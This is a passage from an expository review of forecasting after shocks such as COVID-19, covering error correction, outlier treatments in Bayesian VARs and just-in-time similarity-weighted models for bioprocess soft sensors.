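If the surprise has an even chance of lasting, the forecaster should carry forward almost half of it, but if the chance is one in ten, the forecaster should carry forward hardly any. Carrying forward half gives the same expected error in every row, because the forecast is then wrong by half the surprise whether or not it lasts. Half is therefore the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about p, since any other share has a larger worst-case error.

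The formula also suggests adjusting less after ordinary errors. If the surprise equals one noise standard deviation, the best share drops to p/2. This is only an illustration, because in practice forecasters know neither s nor p, and many shocks fade gradually instead of lasting in full or vanishing at once.

### Weekly forecasts of the pandemic

Doornik, Castle and Hendry tested this approach by publishing forecasts of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths from mid-March 2020. They eventually covered about 50 countries, 50 US states and more than 300 English local authorities. They updated the forecasts about four times a week and predicted no more than seven days ahead. The forecasts contained no assumptions about how the virus spreads or whether lockdowns work.

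In *Modeling and forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic time-series data*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021) split each series into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder. To find the trend, they take short moving windows, use an algorithm to select the few straight-line segments that matter from a large number of candidates, and average the results. They forecast the trend and the remainder separately by averaging several simple models, including one that follows changes rather than levels, then add the latest weekly pattern. They also damp the trends so that a few days of fast growth don't lead to an explosive forecast.

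The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts from many research groups, so one-week-ahead forecasts for US states can be compared. The errors below are medians, as a percentage of the cumulative total.

| Target and period | Rank of the main forecast | Its median error | Average across models | Combined CDC forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, May to July 2020 | 4th of 16 | 1.87% | 2.92% | 1.72% |
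| Deaths, August 2020 to January 2021 | 11th of 30 | 0.97% | 1.16% | 0.85% |
| Cases, August 2020 to January 2021 | 19th of 29 | 1.34% | 1.37% | 0.94% |

The forecasts of deaths were good, especially early on, when epidemiologists had little data. The forecasts of cases were average. The errors look tiny partly because most of a cumulative total is already known a week earlier.

Doornik and colleagues also compared their forecasts with those of Los Alamos National Laboratory for six large Latin American countries. Their median error for deaths was larger than Los Alamos's one day ahead (0.25% against 0.19%) but smaller seven days ahead (0.67% against 0.99%).

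Rapid adaptation was only one reason for these results. Many countries reported fewer deaths at weekends, and Doornik and colleagues added a weekly pattern to their models in July 2020, four months before Los Alamos did. Los Alamos forecasts for Brazil that began on a Monday started from the weekly low and were consistently too low. Doornik and colleagues also used same-day data, whereas some larger models took time to run.

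Their stated ranges were less reliable than their central forecasts. About 10% of outcomes should have been above the range, but for US deaths from August onwards, 23% were.

### Correcting economists' forecasts

Liu and Vasnev give the most detailed recent evidence on adding back past errors. They begin with forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953, which Bates and Granger used in 1969 to show that averaging two forecasts can beat both. The average had a mean squared forecast error of 150, against 188 for the better forecast. Adding half of the previous month's error to each averaged forecast lowered this to 103, a bigger improvement than the averaging gave.

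Their main test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia conducts every quarter. They took the average forecasts for unemployment, GDP, industrial production and consumer prices between 1969 and mid-2025, with price data starting in 1981. They added a fixed share of the last error to each forecast and compared the root mean squared errors with and without this correction. According to earlier research they cite, the correction might work because the average forecast tends to underreact to news, so an error in one quarter often leads to another in the same direction.

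The largest improvement was for consumer prices from 2022 to mid-2025, when adding half the last error reduced the root mean squared error by 30%, but this period has only 14 quarters. Over the full record without 2020 to 2022, adding the best share of the last error reduced the root mean squared error for prices by just 3%, though this excludes the first two years of the inflation surge. Including 2020 to 2022 raises the reduction only to 4%. For the other three series, the reduction without those years was 14% or 15%.

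The next table shows how the reduction in root mean squared error changes with the horizon. Each figure uses the best fixed share, which Liu and Vasnev could identify only afterwards. The first four rows leave out 2020 to 2022.

| Series | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 14% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| GDP | 15% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Industrial production | 15% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
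| Consumer prices | 3% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Consumer prices, 2022 to mid-2025 | 31% | 19% | 20% | 13% |

In the full record, the benefit of the correction almost disappears for forecasts a year ahead. For unemployment, GDP and industrial production, the best share of the last error to carry forward also falls, from about 0.5 to 0.2 at that horizon. Some results for the latest period break this pattern. For example, the correction reduced the error for industrial production by 25% four quarters ahead but increased it two quarters ahead.

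A bigger problem is that nobody could have achieved these gains at the time, because economists answer the survey in the middle of a quarter, before anyone knows that quarter's outcome. The correction for the next quarter therefore relies on an error that can't be calculated yet, a problem known as label delay. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes. One replaces the missing outcome with the economists' own estimate for the current quarter, and the other uses the error from a quarter earlier.

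Either substitute improved the consumer price forecasts from 2022 onwards by 12% or 13% at best. When the share was learned from past data, as a forecaster at the time would have had to do, those forecasts were 2% worse than with no correction for the first substitute and 10% worse for the second. Over the full record without the pandemic, the first substitute improved the unemployment forecasts by 5% but hardly helped the other series, and the second hardly helped any of them. Errors persist, but much of the information they provide is out of date by the time it is available.

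The correction can also fail when errors become less persistent. In one simulation, errors were strongly persistent for the first half and barely persistent after that. In the second half, adding half the last error to the forecast raised the mean squared error by 11%. Adding a share learned from the whole record raised it by 21%, because that share still reflected the earlier period.

### When the last error was an outlier

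The main objection to these methods is that they turn a one-off shock into a second error. If a series falls from 100 to 60 for one month, a forecaster who adjusts the next forecast by the whole error will predict 60 for the month when the series returns to 100.

Reporting errors also distort forecasts. In June 2020, Chile revised its count of confirmed cases upwards without at first correcting the earlier figures. The data appeared to show a sudden surge in infections, and case forecasts rose sharply.

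US unemployment in 2020 is a more serious example. Over the whole period since 1969, including the pandemic, adding half the last error to Liu and Vasnev's unemployment forecasts raised their root mean squared error by 16%. Only 12 of the 226 quarters fall in what they define as the COVID period, but the errors in those quarters were so large that repeating part of them outweighed the gains in all the others. The same adjustment still improved GDP forecasts by 10%.

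The damage a correction does depends on how long the shock lasts. Suppose a model always predicts 100, there is no noise, and the series falls to 60 for one month, three months or permanently. The table shows the total squared error of one-month-ahead forecasts, including the first month of the fall, which every method misses. In the last column, the forecaster adds the average of the model's last three errors to its prediction instead of the latest error.

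| Fall to 60 | No correction | Half the last error | All of the last error | Average of the last three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,133 |
| Three months | 4,800 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 4,978 |
| Permanent, first 12 months | 19,200 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 2,489 |

This supports the proponents' main reply, which is that ignoring a permanent shift does more harm than reacting to a false alarm. A false alarm adds one error, while ignoring a permanent shift causes an error every month until someone refits the model. If the alternative is a one-month outlier, adding back the whole error lowers the expected total error over a year when the probability of a permanent shift is more than one in twelve. Correction even helps with a three-month shock, because it improves two forecasts before it spoils one. However, these figures favor correction because they ignore noise,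 assume that nobody refits the model for a year, and cover only forecasts one month ahead. For forecasts three months ahead, correction can't help with a three-month shock, and adding back the whole error doubles the total error.

The second reply is to smooth the correction. In their VoxEU column, Castle, Doornik and Hendry themselves warned that forecasts become too volatile unless forecasters control how fast their methods adapt. Castle and colleagues also cite a smooth robust forecasting method by Martinez, Castle and Hendry. Averaging the last three errors illustrates the idea. It reduces the additional squared error after a one-month outlier from 1,600 to 533 and adds a third as much noise in ordinary months, but it takes two more months to absorb a permanent shift. After a three-month shock, the averaged correction is slightly worse than no correction, because it reaches full strength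 just as the series recovers.

Doornik and colleagues averaged their COVID-19 forecasts from the last four daily origins. This reduced the median error for US deaths from 0.97% to 0.89% between August 2020 and January 2021. It slightly increased the error for deaths in the earlier period, from 1.87% to 1.91%, and for cases, from 1.34% to 1.37%.

Liu and Vasnev leave the pandemic quarters from 2020 to 2022 out of both the evaluation and the data used to learn the correction. With those quarters excluded, adding half the last error improves the unemployment forecasts by 14%. But a forecaster in the spring of 2020 would have had to decide to ignore the newest errors before knowing whether the change would last.

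## The case for keeping the long record and discounting the shock

Many economists thought forecasters should keep the long record and discount the pandemic shock. In April 2020 US payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record for a single month, because much of the economy had shut down. They argued that such a month contains almost no information about how employment responds to spending in ordinary times, so it should not overturn what decades of data show. The economist Frank Diebold called the pandemic recession "in certain respects a massive burst of noise". Forecasters can keep that noise out of a model in several ways, which differ mainly in how uncertain the resulting forecasts are.

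### How one month can rewrite a model

Most of this work uses vector autoregressions, or VARs, which predict several series from their own past and each other's. With two series, employment e and consumption c, and one past month of each, the equation for employment is

eₜ = k + a·eₜ₋₁ + b·cₜ₋₁ + error

and consumption has an equation of the same form. Real models are much larger, with a dozen or more past months of every series. To keep so many coefficients under control, economists usually fit them by Bayesian methods. They start from a prior, typically the assumption that each series stays near its latest value, and let the data pull the coefficients away from it.

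The standard fitting method, least squares, minimises the sum of squared errors, so extreme months have enormous influence. In a simple example, a single series is measured as the distance from its average, and each month keeps half of the previous month's distance and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Least squares estimates the fraction kept by multiplying each month's value by the previous month's, summing the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared previous values. Over 75 ordinary months, the two sums are about 50 and 100, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

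Now suppose a lockdown pushes the series down to −20. The next month should be about −10, but the lockdown continues and it is −18. That month adds 360 to the first sum and 400 to the second, counting as much as 300 ordinary months, and the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 410/500, or 0.82. If the economy instead reopens quickly and the value is −2, the estimate drops to 90/500, or 0.18.

Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, found that in a quarterly model of six US series, the coefficient linking employment to its own previous quarter fell from 1.28 to −0.12 when the data were extended from the end of 2019 to early 2022.

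### Scaling the shock

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the pandemic months but allow their errors to be larger. They multiply the usual error by a factor that equals 1 through February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, estimated from the data. After May, the part of the factor above 1 shrinks by a fixed percentage every month.

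Once the factors are known, the forecaster divides everything in a month's equation, outcome and inputs alike, by that month's factor and fits the model as usual. Since least squares works with squared errors, a month with factor f gets a weight of 1/f². In the example above, the surprise was 8 standard deviations in either direction. With f = 8, the month's weight is 1/64, and the two estimates change from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.52 and 0.48.

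For a monthly model of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, Lenza and Primiceri estimated factors of about 17, 70 and 20. April 2020 therefore counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. When they treated the three months as ordinary data, the model's responses to a rise in unemployment exploded. When they dropped the months completely, the responses were almost the same as with scaling, so dropping them was acceptable for estimating coefficients.

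*How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022) argues against dropping the pandemic months when forecasting. It takes professional forecasters' predicted path for unemployment, which fell to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% a year later, and uses a model to forecast the other series from it. The central forecasts were broadly similar with and without the pandemic months, but the ranges were much narrower without them, especially for consumption in the first few months. A model fitted only to data up to February 2020 assumes that the next surprise will be as small as those of 2019. The abstract of the 2020 version warned that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", which the published version softened to "may underestimate".

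The right width for forecast ranges depends on how fast volatility returns to normal, and in mid-2020 nobody had data on that. Lenza and Primiceri started from a guess of 20% a month. If errors were 20 times their usual size in May 2020, that rate would leave them at 5 times in December and 2.3 times in May 2021. If the guess was right, a 90% range based on 2019 volatility would have contained only about 26% of outcomes in December. If volatility had already returned to normal by December, the scaled range would have been five times too wide.

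### Dropping the months

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) preferred the simpler approach of fitting an existing model of 11 monthly and quarterly US series only to data up to January 2020. They published the model's forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, then compared them with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

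The model's first forecasts, at the end of April, underestimated the downturn. They predicted a 2.8% fall in GDP for the second quarter and average unemployment of 5.2%, but the actual figures were 9.4% and 13.1%. A month later, the forecasts were too pessimistic. The model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%, but GDP recovered fully over that period and unemployment fell below 6%.

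The May forecast went wrong even though its coefficients were estimated without pandemic data. A VAR forecast starts from the latest values, which here came from the April collapse. Past recessions had faded slowly, so the model projected that this one would too. Discounting a shock removes it from the estimation but not from the starting point. The estimation still mattered, since including the pandemic data lowered the median forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 from about 20% to more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level.

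From July 2020 the forecasts were about as good as the professionals'. The July forecast correctly showed GDP returning to its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021, while the professionals' median was 3% to 5% lower. But unemployment fell faster than the model's 90% range allowed, and both the model and the professionals missed the 2021 rise in inflation.

Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using all later data. In forecasts made in 2021, this gave central forecasts similar to those from Lenza and Primiceri's scaling. But scaling produced much wider forecast ranges, which Schorfheide and Song considered unreasonable for GDP because the estimated scaling factor shrank too slowly. They judged this from charts because a year and a half of forecasts was too short for a formal comparison. The two papers therefore agree about coefficients but disagree about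 how long the economy stayed volatile.

### Models that find their own outliers

Scaling and dropping both require the forecaster to know when the shock happened. The timing was obvious in 2020, but it may not be next time. Alternatively, the forecaster can replace the normal distribution of errors with Student's t-distribution, whose fatter tails give very large errors a higher probability. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, found that this kept the coefficients of a euro area VAR stable.

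Fat tails reduce the weight of unusual months automatically. In a single equation, an error of size e gets a weight of

(ν+1)/(ν+e²)

where ν, the degrees of freedom, is smaller when the tails are fatter. With ν = 5, an error of 1 gets a weight of 1, an error of 8 gets about 0.09, and an error of 70 about 0.001.

Fat-tailed errors reduce a quarter's weight only when the model's error is large, however extreme the inputs are. Bobeica and Hartwig also studied Phillips curves, single equations that predict inflation from the state of the economy. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 cut the estimated effect of the economy on inflation by 40% to 50%, and fat tails didn't help much. Output had collapsed but inflation had hardly moved, so the errors in the inflation equation were too small to reduce the weight of those quarters much. In a VAR, the huge errors in output reduce the weight of the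 whole quarter, including in the equation for inflation.

Another option is to let volatility change over time. Economists had done this long before 2020, but their models usually assume that changes in volatility last. In *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) added a component for outliers. In any month, each series has a small chance of an error 2 to 20 times its usual size, with no effect on later months. Their preferred version also uses a fat-tailed error distribution to account for smaller outliers.

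For payroll growth, the ordinary changing-volatility model estimated that the standard deviation of errors rose from less than 10 to about 60 in April 2020 and was still about 20 in September. It projected each of these levels into the future. The version with outliers and fat tails had a higher peak, about 90, but attributed most of it to April alone. Its lasting component never rose above about 12, and its forecast ranges were much narrower.

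Carriero and colleagues scored the models by the probability each had assigned to the next month's data for 16 US series. The table shows each model's total log score minus that of the ordinary changing-volatility model, so positive numbers are better. In the "missing" version, they treated values very far from a series' median as missing.

| Period | Outliers | Outliers and fat tails | Extreme values missing | Constant volatility |
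|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008 to 2014 | +30 | +22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | +233 | +225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −1 | +3 | −66 | −618 |

This is the best evidence that discarding outliers understates uncertainty. Even after June 2020, the "missing" version gave the actual data a probability about 4,000 times lower per month, on average, than the ordinary model did. The table also shows that modelling outliers barely improved the forecasts after the first four months, and made them slightly worse in the calm years before 2008.

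In a longer test, with forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, allowing for outliers and fat tails barely changed the accuracy of the central forecasts. It did improve the forecast distributions two years ahead for most series, by up to 15% for personal income, which had the most outliers.

### Dummies with adjustable strength

A dummy variable is an input that equals 1 in a chosen period and 0 otherwise. If each pandemic month has its own dummy, the dummies can absorb everything unusual about those months, which has nearly the same effect on the coefficients as dropping the months from the data. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, made the amount absorbed adjustable with a prior that pulls each dummy's effect towards zero. If the pull is very weak, the dummies absorb the whole shock, and if it is very strong, the model treats the months as ordinary data.

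The strength of these priors can be chosen using the data. In a monthly model of eight US series with dummies for March to August 2020, the best setting was 0.05, on a scale where 0.001 effectively drops the months and 5 treats them as normal. That setting discards most, but not all, of the information in those months. The estimated responses to a financial shock were very similar whether Cascaldi-Garcia used these priors, dropped the months or scaled them.

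Separate dummies also avoid Lenza and Primiceri's assumption that the same factor applies to every series. The S&P 500 fell 19% in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008, so a factor of 17 is too large for that series.

Cascaldi-Garcia compared forecasts made with data up to December 2022. Without dummy variables, the model predicted falling employment in 2023 and unemployment of about 4.5% by the end of the year. With the dummies, it predicted flat employment and unemployment of about 4%. Unemployment actually ended 2023 slightly below 4%. This is only one forecast, but it shows that six months of data could still distort a model more than two years later.

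*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) uses measurements of the pandemic instead of dummies. Adding ten pandemic months to the data for a VAR made its responses larger and changed their shape, and including COVID indicators as exogenous variables restored the earlier responses. The indicators explain more than a dummy does, but a forecaster who uses them must also predict the course of the pandemic.

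### Which treatment forecast best?

Hartwig ran the broadest comparison, with forecasts for the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022. The table shows the root mean squared errors of one-year-ahead forecasts from models with 6 and 20 series. The last column is for a forecast of no change from the latest value.

| Series | Untreated, 6 | Fat tails, 6 | Scaling, 6 | Untreated, 20 | Fat tails, 20 | Scaling, 20 | No change |
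|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 30.2 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Unemployment | 35.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| GDP | 30.5 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Consumer price inflation | 6.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In the small model, either treatment removed most of the error in employment, unemployment and GDP, but the no-change forecast was still more accurate for all three. The large model did about as well untreated as treated, though the treatments helped more at one quarter ahead, where scaling cut the GDP error from 6.2 to 4.1. Hartwig considers the large model with scaling the most accurate overall, but calls the evidence only suggestive because it covers nine quarters.

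An untreated shock can improve a forecast, but only by luck. In the previous section's UK GDP example, it helped because it pushed a simple model towards following the latest value. The same kind of distortion did great damage in Hartwig's six-series model.

Hartwig also found that the shock can carry over through the prior, whose strength forecasters usually set from each series' past volatility. Adding the pandemic data raised measured volatility for employment more than sixfold, which made the prior for the coefficients on past employment about 42 times tighter. The tighter prior improved some early forecasts of output and jobs because it muted the shock, but it kept the large model from picking up the inflation of 2021. To avoid this, Hartwig measures volatility from the median deviation, which a few extreme quarters hardly change.

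These comparisons end by early 2022. More recent models tend to combine the treatments. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) adds fat tails to a model with changing coefficients and volatility, because changing coefficients and volatility alone may not cope with the pandemic outliers. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) tests 19 models, including one with Lenza and Primiceri's scaling, on forecasts starting at the end of 2020. The late start follows Schorfheide and Song's advice to judge models separately on the first months of the pandemic, which are unlikely to resemble later conditions.

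### Simpler tools for business forecasts

A company that forecasts bookings or sales one series at a time can discount a shock without a VAR. Forecasters of tourist arrivals, pedestrian counts and mortality face the same choice. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a month but sells only 50 in each of three months of restrictions.

| Tool | Treatment of the three months | Assumption about the next month |
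|---|---|---|
| Dummy variable | An extra term absorbs the missing 50 units | The forecaster chooses: the effect ends, continues or fades |
| Marking as missing | The model skips the three values | Sales return to their earlier behaviour at once |
| Filling in | Estimates of normal sales replace the three values | The same, and the estimates are as reliable as real data |

A dummy variable is the most transparent option because the forecaster has to give it a future value. Setting it to 0 gives a forecast of 100, and leaving it at 1 gives 50. One dummy for the whole period assumes that the shock had the same effect in every month. US airline traffic fell much further in April 2020 than in March, so a single dummy for the average fall would leave large errors in both months. Separate monthly dummies avoid these errors, but then the forecaster has no single effect to project.

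It is also easy to put the dummy in the wrong month. In the earlier example, a dummy for the month of the fall to −20 would change nothing, because the damage came from the following month, when −20 was the input. The dummies must cover every month whose inputs are distorted. In a seasonal model that uses the value from 12 months earlier, this includes the same months of the next year. Otherwise, the forecast for April 2021 will repeat part of the collapse of April 2020.

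Marking the months as missing solves this if the software can handle gaps, because the model then estimates the missing inputs too. It also changes the forecast's starting point. Suppose the shop's sales usually close half the gap to their average of 100 each month. The model forecasts 75 if it uses the last value of 50 as its input, and about 100 if that value is marked as missing. The second forecast is better if the restrictions have ended and much worse if they haven't.

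Filling in the shock period with estimates works with any software because it leaves no gaps in the record. The simplest estimate is the same month of the previous year, adjusted for growth. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) offers a more elaborate method, which removes the 2020 and 2021 figures for series such as industrial production and estimates them from prices and financial data. These estimates still partly reflect the pandemic, because stock prices reacted to it. Users can also keep the original figures, and the paper warns that treating the whole period as a set of isolated outliers would lose important economic information.

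Filled-in values also make a model look more accurate than it is. If 24 of 60 months are estimates that exactly match the model's own values, they contribute no error, and the measured standard deviation of the noise is about 23% too small. Forecasters can avoid this by leaving those months out when they calculate the range.

### When part of the change lasts

All these methods could fail if the pandemic permanently changed the series, as it may have done for US public transit. Forecasters who give April 2020 almost no weight seem to assume that nothing important changed.

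Supporters can reply that the extreme months are a bad guide even to a lasting change. Transit trips were down 82% in April 2020, far below their level in either 2019 or 2026. A forecaster who ignored that spring but used all the later data would have learned about the lasting drop without learning to expect falls of four fifths. Most of these methods allow this. Schorfheide and Song drop only four months, and Lenza and Primiceri gradually restore the weight of later ones. In Hartwig's large model, the versions adjusted for the pandemic revised their coefficients as data from 2021 and early 2022 came in, and with hindsight they tracked all six main series closely.

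This reply is convincing about the extreme months, but a model can include new data and still barely adapt to them. In a monthly record that starts in 1988, as Lenza and Primiceri's does, two years of new data are about 6% of the observations, so a lasting change in level would hardly affect the estimated average. To capture that change, the forecaster would also need a shorter window or a dummy that stays at 1.

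The forecaster must also decide when the shock ended. Schorfheide and Song stop excluding data after June 2020, Cascaldi-Garcia's dummies end in August 2020, and the euro area dataset includes an option to replace figures up to the end of 2021. The choice may not matter much for GDP, because output recovered quickly. Transit trips are still rising slowly, so no obvious date separates the shock from the new normal.

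## The case for learning from similar past cases: just-in-time models

A forecaster who discounts a shock has to decide when it began and ended. Some forecasters avoid this decision by weighting past data according to how closely they resemble the present, instead of by date. In a recession, they learn mainly from earlier recessions, even decades-old ones, and give last year's boom little weight. When conditions return to normal, they give normal years more weight again. On this view, recent data are useful mostly because last month usually resembles this month, and when it doesn't, an older period may be a better guide.

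### From local regression to factory monitoring

The statistician William Cleveland proposed locally weighted regression in 1979. To estimate the outcome at any point, it fits a separate regression in which the nearest observations count most. *Local Model Feature Transformations* (Brown, 2020) explains that this is useful because few relations follow one straight line everywhere, but many are close to straight within a small neighbourhood. Computer scientists call this approach lazy learning because it doesn't fit a model until someone needs a prediction. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011) presents a simpler version, in which the forecast is an average of all past outcomes, weighted by how similar their circumstances were to the present.

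In an early test in economics, Diebold and Nason tried locally weighted regression on ten exchange rates against the dollar in 1990 and found that it didn't improve forecasts, according to *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis, 2020).

The idea did better in industry, under the name just-in-time learning. Manufacturers often need to know a quantity that no instrument measures directly, such as the amount of a nutrient in a tank of living cells. They can estimate it with a soft sensor, a model whose inputs are readings that instruments take all the time. To fit the model, engineers also need true values of the quantity, which are scarce. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) explains that in drug manufacturing, each production run is slow and expensive,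 and skilled staff have to take samples by hand and analyse them. Engineers therefore have good reason to reuse data from old runs.

Khuat, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data*, used a typical version:

1. Store past cases, each with its inputs and its true outcome. They had more than 600 samples from 34 runs.
2. Describe the present case by the same inputs.
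3. Measure its distance *d* from every stored case. They used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between inputs, and defined similarity as e⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0.
4. Keep the closest cases, in their study 30, or keep all of them and weight them by similarity.
5. Fit a small model to these cases.
6. Make the prediction and discard the model. When the true value arrives, add the new case to the store.

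Choosing the number of neighbours involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length. A few close cases give a noisy estimate, and a larger number includes cases that don't resemble the present.

### A recession year against last year

Marcellino and colleagues fit the small model by weighted least squares:

β̂ = (Σ kᵢxᵢ′xᵢ)⁻¹ Σ kᵢxᵢ′yᵢ, with kᵢ = K((z − zᵢ)/H)

Here xᵢ is the row of inputs for past case i, yᵢ is its outcome, and β̂ is the vector of estimated coefficients. The variable z describes current conditions, and zᵢ describes conditions in past case i. The function K turns the difference between z and zᵢ into a weight, and the bandwidth H determines how quickly the weight falls as that difference grows. If H is very large, all cases count equally and the formula becomes ordinary least squares.

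With a single input and no constant, the formula reduces to β̂ = Σkᵢxᵢyᵢ / Σkᵢxᵢ². Suppose a retailer forecasts its autumn sales from its spring sales. It measures both as percentage deviations from the seasonal norm and assumes that the autumn deviation will be β times the spring one. These deviations fade quickly in ordinary years but persist in recessions. The retailer describes conditions by z, the change in the unemployment rate over the year to spring, in percentage points, and gives each past year the weight kᵢ = e^(−|z−zᵢ|/H), with H = 0.5. This year unemployment has risen by 2.0 points and spring sales are 8% below normal.

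| Past case | Change in unemployment | Spring sales deviation | Autumn sales deviation | Similarity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −0.4 | +5 | +1 | 0.008 |
| Year 2 (recession) | +2.2 | −10 | −9 | 0.670 |
| Year 3 | +0.8 | −5 | −3 | 0.091 |
| Year 4 | −0.6 | +6 | +2 | 0.006 |
| Year 5 | −0.4 | −4 | −1 | 0.008 |
| Year 6 (last year) | −0.2 | −5 | −1 | 0.012 |

The weighted sums are about 61.9 and 70.1, so β̂ is 0.88 and the forecast for this autumn is 7.1% below normal. Equal weights would give 4.6% below normal, and last year alone would give 1.6%. If the new recession behaves like the one in year 2, autumn sales will be 7.2% below normal, and that five-year-old case will be a far better guide than last year.

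The forecast also depends almost entirely on that case, which has 84% of the total weight. The effective sample size is 1.4. If something unusual happened to the retailer in year 2, the forecast will repeat its effect.

### Adding recency

A model can combine similarity and recency by multiplying their weights. Suppose the retailer also uses a forgetting factor of 0.5, and last year's case keeps its full similarity weight. The retailer then gradually raises H, which makes similarity matter less.

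| Forgetting factor | H | Weight on the recession year | Weight on last year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 84% | 2% | −7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% | 17% | −6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19% | 42% | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8% | 49% | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 3% | 51% | −2.7 |

In the last row, only the age of a case matters. If the retailer replaced the forgetting factor with a weight of 1 for the latest few cases and 0 for the rest, this row would be an ordinary moving window. Marcellino and colleagues' formula also covers pure time weighting, because z can be the date. A moving window is therefore a similarity method that judges similarity only by closeness in time.

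### Moving windows, time differences and just-in-time models

Engineers also keep soft sensors accurate by refitting them on a moving window of recent laboratory tests, or by modelling time differences. A time-difference model uses the change in the instrument reading since the last laboratory test to estimate how much the quantity has changed, then adds that estimate to the test result. If the link between the two changes is fixed, this is the same as adding back the model's last error.

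These methods suit different kinds of change. Suppose the true concentration in a tank equals the instrument reading plus an offset that can change. The moving window averages the offset over the last ten tests, and the time-difference model uses the offset from the last test. The just-in-time model averages the offset over the ten tests, from 100 stored, whose readings are most similar to the current one. The table shows the expected error, ignoring noise.

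| Situation | Moving window | Time difference | Just-in-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offset drifts by 0.1 per test, with no sign in the readings | 0.55 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| The offset jumped by 4 five tests ago, with no sign in the readings | 2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| The plant has just returned to an earlier state with an offset 4 higher, and the readings reveal it | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The just-in-time model does worst under gradual drift because similar readings can come from tests of any age. It also does badly after an abrupt change to a state it has never seen, since old cases outnumber new ones. But it needs no time to adjust when an earlier state returns, as long as the inputs identify that state and the store contains enough cases from it.

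The time-difference model looks best in the first two rows partly because the example has no noise. It passes on all the noise in the last laboratory test, while the ten-test window passes on only a tenth of the noise variance. Its estimates are also wrong when the slope changes. If a new raw material makes the concentration rise by only 0.5 per unit of the reading, and the reading has risen by 6 since the last test, the model estimates that the concentration has risen by 6 instead of 3. The next test corrects the starting point but not the slope.

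### Tests on living cells

Khuat and colleagues compared just-in-time models with two alternatives in bioreactors, the tanks in which drug makers grow cells. They estimated the concentrations of glucose, lactate and ammonium from Raman spectra, which record how a liquid scatters laser light. An instrument took a spectrum about every 50 minutes, and staff measured the true concentrations twice a day.

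One alternative retrained a model on all 34 past runs plus the new measurements. The other was a recursive regression that started from a single past run of about 30 samples and updated after every measurement, so new data soon had a strong influence. Each method predicted each measurement before learning from it. The table shows the mean absolute error as a percentage of the range of true values.

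| Test run | Quantity | Just-in-time | Retrained on everything | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar recipe | Glucose | 2.22 | 1.98 | 2.17 |
| Familiar recipe | Lactate | 3.59 | 2.60 | 5.59 |
| Familiar recipe | Ammonium | 9.66 | 9.81 | 11.44 |
| New recipe, cell line A | Glucose | 5.46 | 7.21 | 6.40 |
| New recipe, cell line A | Lactate | 2.20 | 3.47 | 2.49 |
| New recipe, cell line A | Ammonium | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.57 |
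| New recipe, cell line B | Glucose | 4.75 | 6.48 | 6.58 |
| New recipe, cell line B | Lactate | 4.10 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| New recipe, cell line B | Ammonium | 7.87 | 9.13 | 8.36 |

In the familiar run, retraining on all the data worked best for glucose and lactate, even though an accident had pushed glucose to about four times its usual level. In the two runs with new nutrients and feeding schedules, the just-in-time model beat full retraining every time. The few new measurements had little influence on full retraining, which also used more than 600 old ones, but they could make up much of the 30 neighbours used by the just-in-time model. The pattern is consistent but comes from only three runs. The models also estimated current concentrations, which is easier than forecasting future ones.

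Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2026), in *Multipath Adaptive Gated Bottleneck Latent ODE with Raman Data Fusion*, used the first three days of a run to forecast nine quantities for the rest of it, up to about 11 days ahead. They had 38 runs under 14 sets of conditions, and for each test they removed all runs from the same batch.

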